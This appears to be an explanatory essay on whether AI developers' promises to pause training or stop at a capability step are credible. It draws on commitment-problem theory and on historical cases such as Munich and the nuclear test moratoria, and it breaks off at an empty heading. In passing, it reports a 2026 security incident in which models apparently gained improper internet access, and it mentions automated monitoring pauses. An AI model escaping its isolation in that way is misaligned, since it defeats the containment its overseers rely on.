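# Can AI developers be trusted when they say a pause or a capability step is the last?

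## What does a developer promise when it says it will stop?

Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The companies that train them include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Several times in 2026, these two companies announced that they had paused, delayed or held back some of their work for safety reasons. Such an announcement works as a promise, and people outside the company have to decide how much to rely on it. To decide, they need to know what has stopped, because developing a model involves several activities and a company can stop one while continuing the others.

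### The stages of development

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns from that data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge, which developers refine in post-training. Post-training includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers reward the model for successful behaviour, such as a correct proof or a program that runs. They then build the model into a product by adding a chat interface, filters, web access or the software that lets it act as an agent. After they deploy the product, they monitor and update it, often through more training.

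A developer can deploy a model externally, to customers, or internally, for its own use. Its researchers may already be using a model that no customer has seen, and the Report notes that outsiders know especially little about internal use.

These stages overlap, so a company can have one model in pretraining, another in RL training and a third on sale in the same week. In August 2026, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer but continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run, which made headlines on 30 November, did not restrict its sales. A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that the company had released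 two new models on 9 November, two weeks after its stock-market filing first mentioned the delay.

Which stage a company halts also matters more than it used to. Developers once got most of their gains from larger pretraining runs. The Report finds that since early 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power while they work on an answer. A developer that halts only pretraining can therefore still produce more capable models for some time from the base models it already has. The halt does eventually limit further gains, because every later stage builds on a base model.

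### Three claims of finality

A claim of finality is a stated or implied assurance that no further step, pause or demand of the same kind will follow. Three such claims about AI are easy to confuse.

- **"This is the last capability step."** A capability step is the training or release of a model clearly more capable than the one before. Here the developer says that it will go no further, and the claim turns out false on the day it trains or releases something clearly stronger.
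- **"This is the last pause."** This is nearly the opposite assurance. Development will go on, and the developer expects no further interruption. Another pause makes the claim false.
- **"This is the last restriction we will ask for."** Suppose a company withdraws some functions from ordinary customers, or asks lawmakers for a new rule, and adds that it will want nothing more. A second request makes this claim false, whatever happens to training.

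The claims also differ in how far the developer controls whether they come true. A developer can make "last capability step" true by not training the next model. "Last pause" is a forecast of how future models will behave in testing, which the developer can't control. A company that feels bound by a promise not to pause again also has a reason to keep training when a problem ought to make it stop, so a listener who cares about safety should not want that promise kept in every case. With "last restriction", further requests depend both on what the company wants and on what its models turn out to be able to do.

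A vague statement such as "we are doing this now so that we get it right" lets each audience hear the promise it wants. Someone frightened of the technology can take it to mean that this is the last capability step, an investor that this is the last pause, and a customer that there will be no more restrictions.

### Has any developer made such a claim?

OpenAI and Anthropic made several public statements between August and November 2026 that touch on whether a pause or capability step will be the last, and most of them suggest it will not be.

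Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September that "when we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added in the same sentence that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise of a last capability step depends on the company's own belief about safety. OpenAI took a similar position in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, saying it would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, than build it in a way that gives up human control. Yet the limits it proposes "can evolve" as confidence in safety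 techniques grows, and Altman's accompanying post, reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), describes them as increasing over time.

OpenAI has all but announced that it will pause again. When it explained in October why it had resumed training after a security incident, it judged its protections sufficient but conceded that future models might find other gaps, as Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reported. It has also made short pauses part of its routine. Fortune (2026) described new monitoring tools that trigger an automatic pause if staff cannot resolve an alert within 30 minutes, which suggests that OpenAI expects to need more pauses.

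Restrictions look just as provisional. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier RL run, and the company expects its own guidelines for doing so to change. The industry was already making provisional commitments well before 2026. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) found that companies' "if-then commitments", which have the form "if a model can do X, then we will have safeguard Y in place", were often vague and explicitly marked as early or preliminary. He thought this was mostly good, because when risks are poorly understood, companies learn faster by publishing rough rules and revising them.

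No developer says in these statements that a pause, a step or a restriction is the last. Developers may have said so elsewhere, but these statements suggest that the usual problem is that a developer gives a limited or conditional assurance and the audience takes it as final. Part of the misunderstanding arises in reporting, which can drop a condition as easily as a limit. In August Altman wrote that OpenAI had paused "some frontier RL training", but The Tribune ran his words under the headline *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, which left out "some".

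### Five questions for reading an assurance

A company might publish a statement such as "We have paused and will resume when it is safe." This sounds responsible and may be sincere. Readers can judge how much it commits the company to by asking five questions.

1. **Which activity stops?** The sentence has no object. The company could have halted one RL run while pretraining, internal use and sales continue. Exemptions belong under this question too. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt, Tech Trenches notes, so the new model may be at work from the first day, and the company itself draws the line between the two kinds of research.

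2. **Until when?** "When it is safe" is a condition, not a date. Anyone with a calendar can check a date, but the date may arrive before the repairs are done. A condition follows the risk more closely, at the price that somebody has to judge whether it has been met. A promise can use both. Anthropic put off its pretraining run from November to January and said that it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

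3. **Who decides that it may resume?** The sentence names nobody, which in practice means the company. Outsiders may not even learn of the decision when the company takes it. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October 2026 and disclosed this on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

4. **What does the exit clause say?** An exit clause is wording that lets the promiser resume, revise or drop the promise. Here the clause is the word "safe", which the sentence leaves undefined. The company could settle on a lower standard next month, or decide that "safe" means "safer than what our rivals are doing", without contradicting anything it wrote.

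5. **What follows if the company breaks the promise?** Nothing that the sentence mentions. It provides for no penalty and gives nobody standing to complain. The real proposals of 30 November have the same hole. Business Standard observed that Anthropic's 14-day wait is one company's experiment, that OpenAI's capability thresholds depend on standards nobody has yet written, and that governments would still have to decide how to enforce any such rule.

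The answers show that the company could hardly break this promise. It could restart everything tomorrow, announce that it now considers the work safe, and still be consistent with what it said. A clumsier promise would give outsiders several ways to tell if the company had broken it: "We have stopped all RL training of models more capable than our current product, including models for internal use. We will not restart before 1 March, or before an outside assessor we have named agrees in writing, whichever is later. If we restart sooner, we forfeit a deposit."

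A developer can still make a vague promise in good faith. A company that has just found a security flaw may not know how long the fix will take or what test the fix should have to pass, so a precise date would be a guess. But even when the company is honest, listeners can rely only on what it has actually promised.

### Lying, abandoning and using the exit

When a developer resumes work that people thought it had given up, it may have lied, as critics tend to say, but there are two other possibilities that look the same from outside.

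Suppose a company announces in March that it will train no larger model until outside testers approve of its safeguards, then starts training one in June without their approval. The announcement may have been a lie, made by managers who had already booked the computing time for June and never meant to wait. Or the company may have made the promise sincerely, then withdrawn it when the board reconsidered after a rival released a stronger model in May. In a third case, the announcement ended with a paragraph, which few people read, saying the rule would lapse if a competitor released a comparable model. A competitor did so, and the company kept to the terms of its promise.

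In March, a listener could have detected the lie only from evidence about the company's intentions, such as internal plans or testimony from staff. A careful reading of the announcement would have revealed the exit clause. Neither check would have exposed a problem with the abandoned promise, because the company meant what it wrote, left itself no exit clause, and only later abandoned the promise. A listener who checks only whether the speaker is sincere will therefore miss two of the three ways an assurance can fail.

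These distinctions are harder to draw in real cases. A company can write an exit clause, expect to use it, and know that the public has heard an unconditional promise. It then misleads the public even though every word it wrote is true. If a policy allows the company to amend it, abandoning a promise looks like using an exit clause. Anthropic's former pledge to pause training if capabilities outran safety, which Semafor reported the company had dropped, raises this difficulty. The change to the text is public, but the text cannot show what the people who wrote the pledge intended.

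These distinctions will apply to a real decision in January 2027, when Anthropic must either begin the pretraining run it put off or extend the delay. Anthropic will judge for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. Its shares have traded publicly since 19 November, so investors as well as the public now act on what it says about stopping and resuming. OpenAI is asking every frontier developer to commit to limits that can rise over time, but as of December 2026 nobody has agreed where those limits should start or who should enforce them.

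## Why can a sincere promise to stop fail later?

A company can sincerely promise to stop and still have good reason to break that promise a year later. Economists and political scientists have studied such failures for decades, mostly in governments, monopolies and states on the brink of war. They call this a commitment problem. Both sides would like the promise to hold, but the promiser will later gain by breaking it and nothing prevents it from doing so. Four of their explanations are relevant to AI developers, but hardly any of this work concerns AI, so each needs checking against the situation of a company that trains models.

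### When the best plan changes

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can ruin its best plan by choosing whatever is best at each moment. In one of their examples, the best outcome is that nobody builds on a flood plain, so the government announces, perhaps sincerely, that it will not pay for dams. People would stay away if they believed this, but they can work out that once the houses stand, the government will prefer building dams to letting the houses flood. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dams.

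A sincere promise to stop can fail later because of time inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best today stops being best when the time comes to carry it out. In a later paper, Kydland and Prescott describe a planner who solves the same problem again after the first period, taking past decisions as given, and gets a different answer.

A two-period model shows why a government may later depart from its own plan. The government sets policies π₁ and π₂, and the public takes actions x₁ and x₂. What people do in period 1 depends partly on what they expect π₂ to be, so a government planning everything at the start considers both how π₂ will affect period 2 and how expecting it will affect x₁. By period 2, x₁ has already happened. A government free to choose again ignores the effect on x₁ and picks a different π₂, unless x₁ does not depend on π₂ or makes no difference to what the government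 wants.

Kydland and Prescott argue that this problem arises even when a government isn't short-sighted. Their government weighs the whole future every time it decides, but no mechanism makes later policymakers care about how their choices affected earlier decisions through expectations. The problem doesn't require a greedy ruler or a divided public either. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it arises even in a society of identical households with identical tastes.

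In an illustration with invented numbers, an AI developer promises not to train a more capable model for 18 months. People's trust in the promise is worth 10 to the company per half-year, because customers like a careful supplier, lawmakers leave the company alone and good researchers agree to join. Training the model would earn 4 in the first half-year, 8 in the second and 16 in the third, but the company would lose that trust for good.

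| What the developer does | Months 0–6 | Months 6–12 | Months 12–18 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the promise, and people trust it | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Keeps the promise for a year, then takes the step | 10 | 10 | 16 | 36 |
| Takes the step at once | 4 | 8 | 16 | 28 |
| Keeps the promise, and people doubt it | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

At the start and at month 6, keeping the promise is worth more to the developer than taking the capability step. At month 12, taking the step is worth 16, compared with 10 for keeping the promise, so the developer breaks the promise.

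If the audience makes the same calculation, lawmakers will expect the company to resume at month 12 and will not drop a bill because of its promise, and a researcher who wants to work somewhere cautious will look elsewhere. Trust is then worth only 3 per half-year. The step is already worth 4, so the company takes it immediately and ends up with 28. It would have had 30 if it could have bound itself in advance. Kydland and Prescott found the same kind of loss in monetary policy. When a government tries to cut unemployment with surprise inflation, people come to expect the inflation, and the government ends up with higher prices and no fewer people out of work.

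If the value of the step in this example keeps doubling, it reaches 32 in the fourth half-year. Over two years, the company then earns 60 by taking the step at once but only 40 by keeping its word. A company that looks that far ahead would not want to bind itself even on the first day. When gains grow this fast, the company can sincerely want to be bound for 18 months but not permanently.

The argument applies to a real developer only if trust brings benefits now that depend on what people expect later, and if the gain from breaking the promise eventually exceeds those benefits. Growing capabilities make the second condition plausible. A competitor that pulls ahead makes standing still a greater disadvantage, but one that has already taken the step may leave less to gain by following. Investors add to the temptation if they would pay more for shares in a company that resumes. Kydland and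 Prescott note that a change of administration alters people's expectations at once, because the new policymakers may want different things. A new chief executive or board has the same effect, because the people who made the promise cannot guarantee what their successors will do.

The comparison with Kydland and Prescott's government is weakest when a developer stops because it doesn't know whether training is safe. If it later finds good evidence that training is safe, resuming would serve the purpose of the promise, whereas the government changes course without having learned anything. Their framework can handle new information, but only if the policy depends from the start on things people can observe, such as the result of a named test. Without such a test, outsiders who see a company resume can't easily tell whether the evidence changed or only the incentive to resume. The numbers also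 leave out conscience. Executives who believe that the step could kill a great many people will subtract something for that from the 16, perhaps enough that they keep the promise.

### The seller who swears there will be no further price cut

*Durability and Monopoly* (Coase, 1972) considers a seller whose only competitor is his later self. Suppose a seller has two copies of a durable good and two possible buyers, one who values a copy at 100 and another who values it at 60. The seller asks 100 and promises not to lower the price later.

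If the first buyer pays 100, the seller can earn another 60 by cutting the price for the second, so he will. The first buyer foresees this and waits. The seller now has both copies left. He can sell at most one at 100, but he can sell both at 60 and take 120, so he cuts the price anyway. He might do better by holding out until the first buyer gives in, but that works only if she believes he will hold out, and the oath was meant to convince her of that.

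A buyer who values a product at 100 and expects its price to fall to 60 will pay a little over 60 to avoid waiting. If waiting reduces her gain by a tenth, buying later is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 to her, so she will pay up to 64 today. The sooner she expects the cut, the closer that figure gets to 60. In a larger market, this happens at each successive price. Once the seller has served the keenest buyers, he has reason to cut the price for the rest, and buyers who know this hold back. Nava and Schiraldi (2018) study this problem for a seller with several varieties of a product in *Differentiated Durable Goods Monopoly*. As *Digital Durable Goods Monopoly* (2025) summarises the theory, a seller who can't commit to future prices can lose most of the advantage of being a monopolist when he and his buyers are patient.

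The closest parallel in AI is a limit on access. A developer might offer a powerful model to a few approved customers at a high price and promise not to expand access. Once those customers have signed, the developer can earn more by selling to the firms it left out. Customers who foresee this will not pay much for exclusivity, which gives the developer even less reason to keep the list short. Investors who want growth and a rival offering a similar model to everyone add to the pressure to expand access.

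How quickly a developer relaxes such a limit depends partly on what relaxing it costs. Kahn (1986), in *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs*, found that when each extra unit costs more to make than the last, a seller who can't commit still produces more at every moment than one who can, but takes longer to reach the efficient total. This may describe wider access to a model fairly well, because serving more customers takes scarce chips. By contrast, *Digital Durable Goods Monopoly* considers sellers who can extend a customer's contracted access at no extra production cost, and switching off a filter for an existing customer seems similar. Limits on what customers can do with a model will therefore probably erode faster than limits on how many customers can use it.

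AI developers differ from a monopolist selling a durable good in two ways that weaken the comparison. First, AI models go out of date, and Karp (1995) showed in *Depreciation Erodes the Coase Conjecture* that when a good wears out, the competitive outcome is only one of a family of possible equilibria. Second, developers mostly rent out their models. EconPort (2006), an economics teaching site, explains that a monopolist earns more by renting out a durable good than by selling it. A renter has no reason to wait for a price cut, because she can pay this month's rent now and the lower rent when it comes. The argument therefore has little bearing on ordinary subscriptions, and more on long contracts and exclusive access.

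It is even less informative about a promise not to train the next model. Buyers who expect a price cut can defeat the seller's promise by holding off on buying, but members of the public who expect another training run have nothing comparable to withhold.

### Concessions that pay for the next demand

In Coase's case, a buyer who holds out loses only time, and giving in does not make the seller any stronger. Political scientists have studied a harsher case, in which every concession strengthens the side that receives it.

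In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) examines why states fight costly wars when a settlement would leave both better off. Part of his answer assumes that the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly and that those motives never change. A state that is growing stronger would like to promise that its demands will stay modest, but the other side already knows that once it has grown, it will demand whatever they would give up rather than fight. If the coming shift in power is large enough compared with the cost of war, the declining state attacks early because, Fearon writes, "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later. He attributes the mistrust to the situation, whatever the leaders' character. Russia's leaders in 1914 might have liked to promise Austria restraint in the Balkans, but he judges that nobody could have enforced such a deal and that it was not worth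 proposing.

In that model, power shifts for outside reasons, such as economic growth. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied cases where the concession itself shifts power, as when one state cedes territory to another. The best-known example is Munich, where Chamberlain gave way to Hitler. Fearon thought firms bargaining over market shares might face the same problem if a larger share helps a firm win a price war.

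His formulas give very different results depending on whether the land adds to a state's strength. Two states each hold half of a territory, and every year one of them may demand more. The other must agree or fight. War would cost the other state as much as the whole territory yields in two years, and both states value next year's income at nine-tenths of this year's.

If land has no effect on military strength, the first state demands 20 per cent of the territory, gets it, and never asks for more, because the second state would fight rather than give up more. If instead each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land, the second state has more to lose from each concession, so it resists harder and yields only 2 per cent a year. But each concession makes the first state stronger, so it demands more the next year. After ten years it has taken 20 per cent of the territory,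 and after 25 years the second state no longer exists.

In the first version, "this is my last demand" is true whether or not the ruler is sincere. In the second it is false even if he means it, because a year later he or his successor finds that he would benefit from making another demand.

Fearon also worked out when the demands end. If extra land adds little to the odds of winning a war, concessions lead to a stable division from almost any starting point. If it adds a great deal, the side that starts out larger keeps making demands until it has all or nearly all of the territory. A promise that a demand is the last one is therefore less credible the more that meeting the demand would strengthen the side making it.

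War never breaks out in this model as long as each small concession shifts power only slightly. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that one condition covers Fearon's various cases. Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what each side could secure by force at time t, B the total value to be shared, and δ the weight each side puts on the next period. Side 1 is the one gaining strength. Bargaining breaks down when

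δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left-hand side is the growth in side 1's power over one period. The right-hand side is what the two sides save by not fighting. If war would destroy a fifth of everything and both sides are patient, a jump of more than 25 percentage points in side 1's chance of winning is enough to cause war. With a slower shift, side 1 can still offer enough to keep the peace while it is weak.

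*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to states, arguing that commitment problems in the run-up to superintelligence create a serious risk of pre-emptive war. Applying the argument to a single developer, whose demands are usually for permission, takes a further step. A government might let the company use a new model for internal research if it promises to ask for nothing more. If that model helps to build a better one, or if public offices come to depend on it, the company returns with more to offer or withhold. The argument holds only if the concession adds to the company's bargaining power, not just its income. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, would be the extreme case, because a small lead could then quickly grow into a large one.

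The same reasoning applies to people who ask for restrictions. A developer may refuse a reasonable first rule because the agency enforcing it would gain the staff and authority to impose a second. A regulator who sincerely says "this is all we want" therefore has the same trouble being believed.

In one of Powell's models, the faction that controls a state goes to war even though the state as a whole would do better to settle, because victory improves the faction's chances of staying in power. Managers whose jobs depend on staying ahead of rivals could likewise restart a training run even though the company as a whole would do better to leave it stopped.

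AI companies differ from the states in Fearon's and Powell's models mainly in having a government above them that can enforce a deal. That government can write an agreement into law, take the company to court, or withdraw an earlier concession by statute. This difference matters less if the company can move abroad, if the government has come to rely on it, or if nobody can undo what the concession made possible. Fearon and Powell also assume that both sides know how power is shifting, whereas outsiders often don't know what a developer's unreleased AI model can do.

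### Steps too small to resist

Fearon calls taking these 2 per cent slices "salami tactics", a term he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Each slice is too small to be worth a fight, so a threat to fight over it would not be credible.

Suppose a developer plans 20 small steps, each of which does 1 unit of harm to an objector. Objecting, whether through a lawsuit, a boycott or a resignation, would itself do him 5 units of harm. He would fight a single step that did 20 units of harm, but he lets each of the 20 small steps pass because it harms him less than objecting would.

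Telling an objector "this is the last step" can discourage him from objecting, because he then weighs a loss of 1 from the step against a loss of 5 from objecting. If he expects 19 more steps, he should weigh 20 against 5 and object now. But objecting now is worthwhile only if it stops the whole series. If it stops one step and the company can try again next month, he loses 5 to avoid losing 1, even if he foresees the later steps. In Fearon's model, the losing state foresees the entire sequence and still gives way every time.

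Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) suggests a way to make a promise to stop more likely to hold. Its best-known point is that a negotiator can gain by giving up his own freedom to yield. A buyer who has bet a third party a large sum that he will not pay above a certain price has a believable reason to refuse. An objector can do something similar by setting a limit in advance and arranging to lose something if he lets a step past it. A developer could also arrange to lose something if it breaks its own promise. But a developer can make stopping harder too, since signing long contracts for chips or selling a model it has not yet trained makes stopping expensive.

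How well this describes AI development depends on how finely a developer can divide the work. A large pretraining run is hard to divide because it has a start date and ties up many chips. Much of post-training comes in smaller pieces, and recent gains have increasingly come from post-training. Fearon found that when only sizeable steps are possible, a patient defender will fight rather than make even the smallest concession, so either war breaks out or the status quo freezes. An objector should therefore find it easier to resist the next pretraining run than the next round of RL training. Competition makes each step look smaller, because a developer can present it as merely matching what a rival already sells. Staff turnover has the same effect, because people who join after the tenth step take it as their starting point.

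Small steps are not evidence of bad faith, though, because a developer may take them to test each one. Someone worried about safety may well prefer 20 tested steps to one leap. The steps may also turn out to be unequal. If a modest training run unexpectedly produces a dangerous ability, that step does far more than 1 unit of harm, and the objector who let it pass made a mistake by his own standards.

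### When reputation holds a promise together

The main reply is that companies deal with the same customers, governments and staff for years, so a company that breaks its word suffers for it later. The political scientist Tingley summarises a large body of experiments and case studies in which people and states cooperate more when they expect to meet again.

A change to the first example shows the strength of the reply. Suppose breaking the promise brings in a single payment of 16 and nothing afterwards, while trust still earns 10 per half-year for as long as the company keeps its word. If the company values each half-year at nine-tenths of the one before, trust is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which adds up to 100, far more than the payment. But if the company fears that a rival will soon put it out of business, and so values each half-year at only three-tenths of the one before, trust is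 worth about 14, which is less than the payment. In general, a single payment G tempts the company only if G is greater than T/(1 − δ), where T is what trust earns per period and δ is the weight the company gives the next period relative to the current one.

So reputation can hold a company to its promise only if the company expects to last long enough to benefit from being trusted. Reputation also works better when breaking the promise pays only once, but a trained model keeps earning, and in the original example its earnings grow. Patience then makes a company more tempted to break its promise, because a patient company gives more weight to the later years, when the forbidden step earns more. Reputation can offset this only if trust becomes more valuable at roughly the same rate, which might happen if customers care more about safety as models become more powerful.

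People must also find out about a breach soon enough to react, and be willing to withdraw something the company values. OpenAI disclosed its October restart three weeks afterward, and a company that resumed quietly, with no plan to disclose, could benefit from both trust and training for longer. A developer that resumes early may damage its reputation with regulators but improve it with investors who wanted a reliable producer of new models, so knowing that a developer cares about its reputation isn't enough to predict which promise it will keep.

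Fearon adds that reputation can support a promise only if the parties meet often enough in sufficiently similar situations. A company's record of keeping small promises about release dates is therefore weak evidence of what it will do when a model could be worth hundreds of billions. Repetition also doesn't help when one betrayal can end the relationship. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, since the victim could not retaliate. A developer may see itself as the potential victim if it thinks that stopping while a rival continues would destroy it. The public may be in that position if the forbidden step leads to a catastrophe or to a lead that nobody can challenge.

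Tingley notes that some theorists have suggested breaking a bargain into stages so that the parties always have a next stage to lose. A developer could make a series of short promises, each with a date and a check, and build a record that outsiders can judge. This approach suits pauses, because they recur, but not a promise never to take another capability step. The company makes that promise once, and its first real test may come when the company has the most to gain from breaking it.

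## How have earlier claims of a last demand or last step turned out?

Governments have often said that a demand or a weapons test would be their last, or have stopped doing something and let others believe they had stopped for good. Four episodes are documented well enough to compare what the speaker promised with what the listeners knew and what happened next. In the first, a government told its neighbour that a demand was its last. In the other three, governments limited something they were doing or funding themselves, which is closer to an AI developer's position.

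### Hitler's "last territorial demand"

In September 1938, Adolf Hitler threatened war with Czechoslovakia over the Sudetenland, a border region where about three million German speakers lived. On the 26th he told a crowd in Berlin that the Sudetenland was "the last territorial demand I make in Europe" but one he would never give up, according to *FINAL ISSUE*, a cabled report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The Nuremberg trial transcript on PHDN, a history website, shows that prosecutors later read almost the same sentence to the judges from a German newspaper.

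Hitler attached a condition to part of this assurance. In the extract from the speech that the prosecutors filed as *German Assurance to Czechoslovakia of 26th September 1938*, he promised to lose interest in the Czech state, and even to guarantee it, but only once the Czechs had settled with their other minorities "peacefully and without oppression". He did not say who would judge whether they had.

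Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, had plenty of evidence against believing Hitler. In 1935 Hitler denied any wish to annex Austria. In March 1936, as he sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland, he said Germany had no territorial claims in Europe. He annexed Austria two years later, and the Nuremberg index lists a German assurance to Czechoslovakia dated 12 March 1938, the day German troops crossed the Austrian border. Chamberlain flew to Germany on 15 September 1938 and accepted the principle of handing over the Sudetenland. When he returned on the 22nd with French and Czech agreement, Hitler increased his demand and insisted on occupying the region almost at once.

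On 24 September, Chamberlain still told his cabinet that he did not think Hitler would deliberately deceive a man he respected. He could not have known that Hitler had signed a military directive in May declaring his firm decision to smash Czechoslovakia.

Germany, Italy, Britain and France signed the Munich agreement on 30 September 1938, without Czechoslovakia's participation. It gave Germany the Sudetenland in stages over ten days. In an annex, Germany and Italy promised to guarantee the rest of Czechoslovakia once it had settled the claims of its Polish and Hungarian minorities. Poland took its share in October, and Germany and Italy themselves fixed the new Hungarian border in November. Germany never gave the guarantee. Hitler had ordered his forces on 21 October to prepare to destroy the remaining state, and they occupied Prague on 15 March 1939.

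The claim lasted less than six months. In his Reichstag speech of 28 April 1939, Hitler denied breaking the Munich agreement and argued that nobody could have regarded it as final.

This was a lie, as distinguished earlier from abandoning a promise or using its exit clause, because the speaker already intended the next step. The directives that prove it emerged after the war, from captured German archives. The concession also made the next step easier, because most of Czechoslovakia's border fortifications stood in the Sudetenland. The country might have fought in September, but without those fortifications it had little to fight with in March.

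British leaders could accept Hitler's assurance without believing it. Ripsman and Levy, in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, argue that these leaders understood the Nazi threat, did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war, and were mainly buying time to rearm. That fits poorly with what Chamberlain told his cabinet about Hitler's good faith, though a government can hope an assurance is true and plan for it to be false. A listener's acceptance is therefore weak evidence that an assurance deserves belief, since the listener may have accepted it to gain time.

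### Three powers stop testing nuclear weapons

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, and none of them tested again for almost three years. Many people hoped testing was over, but none of the three governments had said so.

The Soviet Union was the first to announce that it would stop nuclear testing, on 31 March 1958. It had just finished a large test series and knew that the Americans were about to start one, and it reserved the right to resume if the others kept testing. In August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for one year from 31 October, when treaty talks were due to open in Geneva. He would renew the suspension a year at a time if the talks made progress and the parties set up an inspection system. All three powers then hurried to test before the deadline. The Americans alone fired 37 devices in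 seven weeks. The Soviets fired two more in the first days of November, after the talks had begun, and then stopped as well.

Over the next year the promises became looser. In August 1959 the Soviet government said that it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. On 29 December, Eisenhower announced that the United States would consider itself free to test again once the year ended, and promised only to give notice first.

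That Soviet condition soon caused trouble because France, a Western power, had never joined the moratorium. It exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The Soviet government could therefore argue that the West had resumed testing, even though the Americans and British had not.

On 10 July 1961, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists that nuclear tests would resume in the autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note objecting that this would help the Americans more, and Khrushchev publicly rebuked him for meddling in politics. The government announced its decision at the end of August and began testing on 1 September. It exploded more than 50 devices in about two months, including the largest bomb ever tested, at roughly 50 megatons. By then the two sides were in a crisis over Berlin. Soviet designers had new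 weapons to try, and Khrushchev wanted to show strength, so he had much more to gain from resuming tests than in 1958.

He broke his word if "the Western powers" is read narrowly, though he may well have meant the promise when he made it. On a broad reading, he used an exit clause. The moratorium was fragile either way, because it left the laboratories, designs and test sites in place and let each government decide for itself when its own conditions had lapsed.

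The Geneva negotiations had mostly been about whether outsiders could detect a secret test. Experts from both sides had agreed in 1958 that a worldwide network of some 180 monitoring posts could identify most underground explosions above about 5 kilotons. American scientists soon concluded from their latest tests that telling an explosion from an earthquake was harder than the experts had thought, and the two sides never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The Soviets then resumed testing openly, with explosions that anybody could detect, but the West had missed the preparations, which must have taken months for a series of that size and went on while the diplomats were still talking. The United States answered with underground tests within two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962.

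President Kennedy said that March that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. But in June 1963 he declared that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere, and in August the three powers signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did not provide for inspections, but each side could detect violations with its own instruments. It banned less than the moratorium had, so all three could go on developing weapons through underground tests, and they did for decades. None of the three has tested in the atmosphere since.

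### France's two last tests

France has twice announced that a series of nuclear tests would be the last of its kind, and both claims have held so far.

The first case concerned the nuclear tests that France had been conducting in the atmosphere over Polynesia since 1966. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 because of the fallout. In 1974 the French president and his ministers announced that the tests planned for that summer would be the last in the atmosphere, since France was ready to test underground. In December the Court decided that it no longer needed to rule on the dispute. It held that France's statements were legally binding, because a state that publicly declares what it will do, intending to be bound, is bound even if no other state has promised anything in return.

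France kept this promise to end atmospheric tests, but went on to explode well over a hundred devices underground in the same atolls. When it prepared a new series in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case. The Court refused because the earlier case had been about atmospheric tests. Anyone who took the promise to mean an end to all testing would have been wrong for more than 20 years.

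The 1995 nuclear test series began badly for French credibility. President Mitterrand had suspended testing in April 1992 and predicted that no successor would resume it. His successor, Jacques Chirac, announced on 13 June 1995, less than a month after taking office, that France would carry out up to eight more tests and then sign a treaty banning them all. Only weeks earlier, the nuclear powers had promised "utmost restraint" in testing while they negotiated that treaty. Chirac was therefore promising to stop for good just as he ended a pause. In response, rioters burned part of the airport in Tahiti, shoppers abroad boycotted French wine, and the UN General Assembly deplored the tests.

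France carried out six nuclear tests between 5 September 1995 and 27 January 1996. Two days after the sixth, Chirac announced that the series was over and that France would never test again. France has not tested since. In March 1996 it signed the protocols to the treaty that makes the South Pacific a nuclear-free zone. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September, ratified it in April 1998, and had dismantled the Pacific test centre by the end of July 1998.

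Chirac's claim held when the pause of 1992 did not, partly because the military had finished its work. Mitterrand's pause had interrupted that work, and the military was unhappy because it still needed to approve a new submarine warhead and collect data for computer simulations that would later replace explosions. The six tests under Chirac let it do both. The French government also made testing hard to resume. Building another test site would take years and be impossible to hide, and a president who resumed testing would openly violate a ratified treaty.

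Even so, the test-ban treaty has never come into force, because 44 listed states must ratify it and several have not. Its worldwide network of monitoring stations operates anyway. France also kept improving its weapons through simulation, so the claim was again about a method. An AI developer could similarly give up larger pretraining runs and keep improving its models through post-training.

### A pause on research funding

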